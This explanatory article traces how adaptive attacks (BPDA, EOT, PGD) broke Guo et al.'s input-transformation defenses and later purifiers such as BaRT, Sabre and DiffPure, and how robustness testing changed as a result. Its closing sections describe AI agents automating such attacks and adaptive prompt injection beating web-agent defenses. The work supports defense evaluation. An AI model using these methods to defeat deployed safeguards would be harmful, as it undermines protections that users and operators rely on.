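Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that labels 78.0% of unaltered images correctly. They chose 1,000 test images at random and gave each a random target class. Across all their experiments, they ran gradient descent until the attack converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps, whereas Guo and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack for 100. Even with the strongest transformation, the classifier gave every image its target label, so accuracy was 0%. The normalized L2 dissimilarity was 0.01, a sixth of the 0.06 in Guo et al.'s tables. Attacks of this size that did not account for the transformation had left accuracy above 60%.

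The attack paper gives the root-mean-square change per pixel value as 0.05 in the text but 0.005 in the table of results. A picture's normalized dissimilarity equals the root-mean-square change divided by the root-mean-square pixel value. Pixel values never exceed 1, so a change of 0.05 would mean a dissimilarity of at least 0.05. A change of 0.005 gives a dissimilarity of 0.01 if the root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5, which is ordinary for a photograph. The table is therefore almost certainly right, and the change was little more than one step on the 255-point scale.

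The paper reports this result for the strongest of the five transformations and gives no separate scores for the others. It reports no attack on a combination of transformations, though combinations had produced some of Guo et al.'s best scores. Athalye et al. cite He et al.'s finding that an ensemble of defenses is usually not much stronger than its strongest member.

A larger gap is that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner don't mention retraining. Guo et al.'s defense worked much better after they trained new networks on transformed pictures, and they released eight such networks, built on ResNet-50, ResNet-101, DenseNet-169 and Inception-v4. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner name only a standard Inception v3, which is not among them. The published 0% therefore applies to transformations in front of an ordinary network, the setting of Guo et al.'s first experiment. It's hard to see how retraining would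 have saved the defense. BPDA and EOT work with any network whose weights the attacker has, and they compute the gradient on transformed pictures, which a retrained network handles best. Guo et al. also trained their networks on transformed clean pictures, not on adversarial ones. Retraining might have forced the attacker to make somewhat larger changes, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did not measure this.

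### The dispute over the threat model

Guo et al.'s published scores come from black-box and gray-box tests, but Athalye and colleagues counted the paper among those that claim white-box robustness. If Guo et al. claimed only that their defense resists an attacker who is unaware of it, the 0% result does not refute that claim.

The history of the paper supports the attackers' reading. Guo et al. adopted the gray-box label only after the first version, posted on October 31, 2017. There they called the attacks on their retrained networks white-box and described an adversary who "knows the input transformations that are used as a defense". The accuracies in that version's table match those they later labeled gray-box, and they still call these attacks "whitebox" in their released code. The first version therefore credited the attacker with knowledge that the attacks never used, and the new label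 corrected that description.

In the revised paper, Guo et al. still aim for defenses that work when the adversary has information about them, and they still attribute the defenses' strength to randomness and the lack of a usable gradient. This explanation makes sense only for an attacker who knows about the transformation and tries to differentiate through it, but their experiments measured resistance to an attacker who did not know about it. Athalye and colleagues reproduced those results and then showed that an informed attacker could defeat the defenses.

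Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also noted, citing personal communication with Guo et al., that the defense may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how the quilting works. A secret patch collection could serve as a kind of key. But the patches came from random positions in public photographs, so an attacker could assemble a similar collection and average over many quilts made from it. Neither paper tested how well this would work. Relying on such secrecy would also mean giving up part of what Guo et al. set out to achieve when they invoked Kerckhoffs.

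### The other defenses at ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues attacked the input transformations as part of a wider study of defenses at ICLR 2018. Of the 13 defense papers they counted there, nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of those nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six completely and one partly. The partly broken one, Defense-GAN, replaces a picture of a handwritten digit with the closest one that a generative model can produce. It kept 55% accuracy. The two defenses that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training. The stronger, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, trains a network on adversarial examples found by an iterative attack. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the claims made for it. Madry and colleagues' network is fully differentiable,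 which Guo and colleagues had listed as a disadvantage of adversarial training.

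## What the case changed in the testing of robustness claims

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner followed their attacks with advice on how to test a defense. They acknowledged that much of it repeated earlier work, but they could now illustrate it with seven peer-reviewed defenses that had failed.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results which suggest that an attack is failing for want of a good gradient, even though adversarial examples exist.

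| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterated attacks | An iterated attack should be strictly stronger, so it has probably become stuck |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can |
| Attacks with no limit on the change succeed less than 100% of the time | An attacker who may repaint the whole picture can fool any classifier |
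| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none | Blind search, even over 100,000 points, should not beat a search that has a direction |
| A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | The larger budget includes every image that the smaller one allows |

Thermometer encoding had shown one of these signs before anyone broke it. Its designers reported that a version with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under their own white-box attack, yet adversarial images made on another network cut accuracy to 67%. BPDA later cut accuracy to 30%.

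Guo and colleagues' results contain two of the warning signs. With total variation minimization, the one-step FGSM lowered accuracy more than the ten-step I-FGSM. With quilting in front of an ordinary network, stronger attacks hardly lowered accuracy. These signs suggest that an attack is weak, but not why, so neither result directly showed that the transformation was missing from the attacks.

### Claims that others can test

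Researchers had been using words such as "gray-box" in different senses, so Athalye and colleagues advised listing what the attacker knows: the network's architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, and the random draws or only their probabilities. The list should also cover whether the attacker may query the model. They thought a compelling threat model should at least give the attacker the architecture and training algorithm and allow queries. Queries alone would have made Guo and colleagues' tests harder, because an attacker who can query the defended classifier can find out which images survive the transformation without knowing that there is one. Athalye and colleagues also rejected limits on the attacker's computing time, because a defense is not more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

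Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommend that a robustness claim state the accuracy, the perturbation budget and the attacker's access, for example 90% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.031 with full white-box access. In this form, one of Guo and colleagues' results would be 48% accuracy at an average dissimilarity of 0.06 against an attacker who has the network but doesn't know about the total variation minimization. Readers could then see at once that the result didn't cover an attacker who knows about it. Guo and colleagues did follow the recommendation to publish code, and theirs was one of only four defenses in the study with complete public code.

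The rule requiring an adaptive attack would have exposed the transformation defense. Researchers design such an attack after the defense is final and with full knowledge of it. Athalye and colleagues compare this attack to the test data in machine learning. A researcher who changes the defense afterward has to design a new attack.

They also recommended running many attacks and scoring each image by whichever attack works best on it. Suppose two attacks on three images give these results:

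| | Attack A | Attack B | Better attack for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | Fooled | Correct | Fooled |
| Image 2 | Correct | Fooled | Fooled |
| Image 3 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Accuracy | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A real attacker can try several attacks on an image and keep whichever result works. Guo and colleagues scored each of their four attacks separately, and the lowest accuracy they reported for quilting was 30.51%. If they had counted an image as correct only when the classifier withstood all four attacks on it, accuracy could have been anywhere from 0% to 30.51%, depending on how often the attacks succeeded on the same images.

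### From advice to common practice

In 2019, Carlini, Athalye and seven co-authors, including Papernot, Goodfellow and Madry, expanded the advice into a long checklist, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. It added tests such as running a gradient-free attack, adding random noise of the permitted size and removing parts of the defense one at a time. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry broke thirteen more defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The same year, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks with no settings to tune, and Croce and colleagues launched the RobustBench leaderboard.

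AutoAttack made it easy to compare defenses, but a fixed set of attacks can't adapt to each defense. Carlini (2024) points out in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that Croce and Hein themselves described AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary. Later input-transformation defenses show the risk of using a standard attack instead of one designed for the defense.

### Barrage of Random Transforms

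Edward Raff and colleagues took random transformations much further in 2019 with Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT). According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), BaRT draws on ten groups of transformations, including JPEG compression, swirling, zooming and color changes, and applies a random selection in random order with random settings. Raff and colleagues attacked the whole defense with BPDA and EOT, a test that Guo and colleagues had left out, and reported a robust accuracy 24 times that of adversarial training.

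Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT for *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* because Raff and colleagues couldn't release their code. Sitawarin and colleagues tested it on ten ImageNet classes with an L∞ budget of 16/255. For BPDA, Raff and colleagues had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation. When the attack used such networks for most transformations, accuracy was 52%. It was 36% when the attack replaced every transformation with the identity to compute gradients, and 25% when it used exact derivatives wherever they existed and trained networks elsewhere.

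The learned stand-ins were therefore worse than the crudest possible one. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of a learned stand-in could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the network couldn't imitate a crop, which moves pixels much farther. The networks were also trained on untransformed images but received partly transformed ones during an attack. And because BaRT chains several transformations, one bad stand-in could make the whole gradient inaccurate.

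Sitawarin and colleagues then tuned the strongest random defense they could build from 33 transformations, replacing the non-differentiable ones with smooth versions. An ordinary EOT attack left it with 71% accuracy, and AutoAttack combined with EOT left 85%. Their own attack, which used a different loss and optimizer, left 6%. So a standard attack could be far too weak even with exact gradients and averaging over random draws. They recommended that future random defenses use only differentiable transformations, so that others can test them reliably, whereas Guo and colleagues had asked for non-differentiable ones.

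### Sabre

Sabre, which Alec Diallo and Paul Patras presented at a leading security conference in 2024, filters noise from an input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. The published results contained several warning signs. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under a 20-step attack. In another test, accuracy was about 92.66% at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture solid gray. Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a screenshot of the results, and it identified both problems.

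Carlini broke four successive versions of the code, each with a change of about one line. Diallo and Patras had tested the filter in the original version using BPDA with the identity, although the filter was already differentiable. This replaced a useful gradient with a worse one, and removing BPDA brought accuracy on small color photographs to 0%. Diallo and Patras then added a rounding step with a supposedly smooth substitute, but the substitute's slope pointed the wrong way almost everywhere, and Carlini broke this version by adding BPDA.

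The third version rounded values to eight levels, the 3-bit depth that Guo and colleagues had used. Rounding made the gradient zero, so the standard attack made no progress and accuracy appeared to be 90%. Carlini left out the rounding while computing the attack, restored it for the final test and measured 0% accuracy.

The fourth version had no rounding, but an attack that followed its gradient made the classifier more accurate. Carlini demonstrated this in a 2024 talk to AI alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. The classifier got 92% of unaltered pictures right and 100% of a sample of attacked ones. When Carlini reversed the sign of the attack's step, accuracy fell to 5%.

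Diallo and Patras replied that Sabre filters more strongly when an input contains more noise, which would explain better results under attack. They also said that designing attacks against Sabre was outside the scope of their paper. Stronger filtering may explain a rise in accuracy under a standard attack, but it doesn't show how Sabre would perform against an attacker who knows how the filter works. Six years after the attack on Guo and colleagues' defense, reviewers at a top conference had accepted another defense without an adaptive test.

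### Diffusion purification

The most active line of work on cleaning images now uses diffusion models, which are generative models that learn to remove noise in many small steps. DiffPure, from 2022, adds enough random noise to an image to mask an adversarial perturbation, then uses the model to recover a clean image for an ordinary classifier. Every step is differentiable, but backpropagating through dozens of them takes a lot of memory.

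DiffPure's designers ran AutoAttack with an approximate gradient and reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used exact gradients with EOT and found only 55.96%. The same attack lowered the accuracy of GDMP, a related purifier, from a claimed 90.10% to 40.97%. *ADBM* (2024) argues that earlier tests had still used too few steps or too few random draws, and reports 42% to 49% for a version of DiffPure with five denoising steps.

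Many researchers used BPDA to avoid the computation needed for the gradient. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, observed that BPDA was considered the strongest adaptive white-box attack for most purification defenses. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used several attacks on the same purifiers, including projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterated attack like I-FGSM that keeps every step within the budget. They combined PGD with EOT and computed gradients through a shortened version of the purifier. The figures are percentages of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

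| Purifier | BPDA with EOT | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.90 | 66.73 | 47.98 |
| GDMP | 79.88 | 64.48 | 36.72 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 88.40 | 69.92 | 56.05 |

BPDA is the weakest of the three attacks on every purifier, more than 30 points behind PGD. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives a plausible reason. The identity function approximates JPEG compression or blurring reasonably well, but a diffusion purifier makes larger, structured changes even to clean images.

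A learned stand-in for a defense doesn't necessarily help an attacker. *Keep It Real* (2025) trained a network to imitate a diffusion purifier, but attacking through that network left accuracy at 69%, no lower than without an attack. The paper then attacked a weaker purifier, with few enough steps (nine) to compute the full gradient, and accuracy averaged 28%. Part of that drop may come from the weaker purifier.

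BPDA has continued to work against simpler transformations. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, tested JPEG compression at quality 50 on four ImageNet classifiers with an L∞ budget of 4/255. PGD attacks that did not account for the compression left between 19% and 41% accuracy. With BPDA and EOT, accuracy was 0% on all four classifiers, and between 0% and 11% when the defense was BaRT.

Guesmi and Shafique's own defense, a set of small learned filters, has the opposite problem. It is differentiable, and on all four classifiers it scored higher under BPDA with EOT than under EOT alone, for example 60% against 54% with PGD. They quote the higher figures when comparing it with other defenses, but the lower ones are the better estimate of its robustness.

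BPDA has become a routine check, and a defense can pass it because the stand-in for its transformation is poor, so a high score may not show robustness. A low score is still valid, since an image that fools the real defense is an adversarial example however the attacker found it. This isn't an objection to the method as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described it in 2018, which requires a stand-in that resembles the transformation. Counting the defense as having failed on an image if any of several attacks succeeded would also have caught the problem, because PGD's successes would have counted even where BPDA failed.

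Papers from 2026 differ in how they attack purifiers. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, report both kinds of attack, and DiffPure again scores far higher under BPDA with EOT (81%) than under PGD with EOT (51%). Their own purifier scored 88% under PGD with a one-step approximation of the gradient, but 71% when they ran AutoAttack through the full process on 128 images. A version with an additional model of adversarial changes scored 87.5% in the same test. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) describes a way to obtain full gradients with less memory, by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. But *PurSAMERE* (2026) still compares purifiers under BPDA attacks, and reports an average accuracy of 66% for its own. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) also uses BPDA with the identity, in this case on audio, because the true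 gradient takes too much computation.

Sun and colleagues' PGD attack takes 200 steps with 20 random draws each, or 4,000 runs of the purifier per image. At the 3.9 seconds they measured for one full DiffPure run, doing these runs one at a time would take more than four hours per image. They used a shortened purifier for the gradients and tested only 512 images. Yet an attacker who needs to fool a classifier only once may be willing to wait, which is why Athalye and colleagues warned against counting computing time as robustness.

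### Automating the attacks

AI agents might carry out adaptive attacks if these take too much expert time. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the code of published defenses and asked them to produce adversarial images. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of defenses rewritten as clean teaching exercises, but only 37% of those in researchers' original code. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%, respectively. These mid-2025 scores are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026, because newer models have replaced the ones tested.

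The first version of the study, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), shows where the agents got stuck. The researchers counted a defense as broken if its accuracy fell below half of its normal level. The agent that did best on the 51 real-world implementations got 31 to run in a usable form, made 22 differentiable, carried out a one-step attack on 13 and an iterated attack on 11. Getting messy research code to run was the largest obstacle. After that, most failures involved the problems that Athalye and colleagues had described in 2018. Almost every defense that agents could run but not make differentiable contained a non-differentiable step with no obvious smooth replacement. In one case, an agent invented a gradient that was the sum of the input pixels. When a gradient existed but did not give a useful direction for the attack, the agents never found the right fix.

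### Language models

In the 2024 talk, Carlini warned alignment researchers that they faced a harder version of the same testing problem. He estimated that image researchers had written more than nine thousand papers on adversarial examples, yet the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had barely risen since 2020. Images are easier to test because the tester knows the correct label and can follow a gradient towards a wrong one. A mathematical function that detects whether a language model has explained how to build a bomb is much harder to write. An attacker also has to search through discrete words, where the usual gradient methods don't work directly.

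Carlini granted that text might be easier to defend than images, because a prompt can be changed in far fewer ways. He worried more that nobody would be able to tell whether a defense had worked. He claimed that he could judge an image defense in two days, and doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model. Recent tests of defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads, support this warning. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* that attackers who adapted to a defense usually got past it. Earlier studies had found the same for defenses that withstood fixed attacks.
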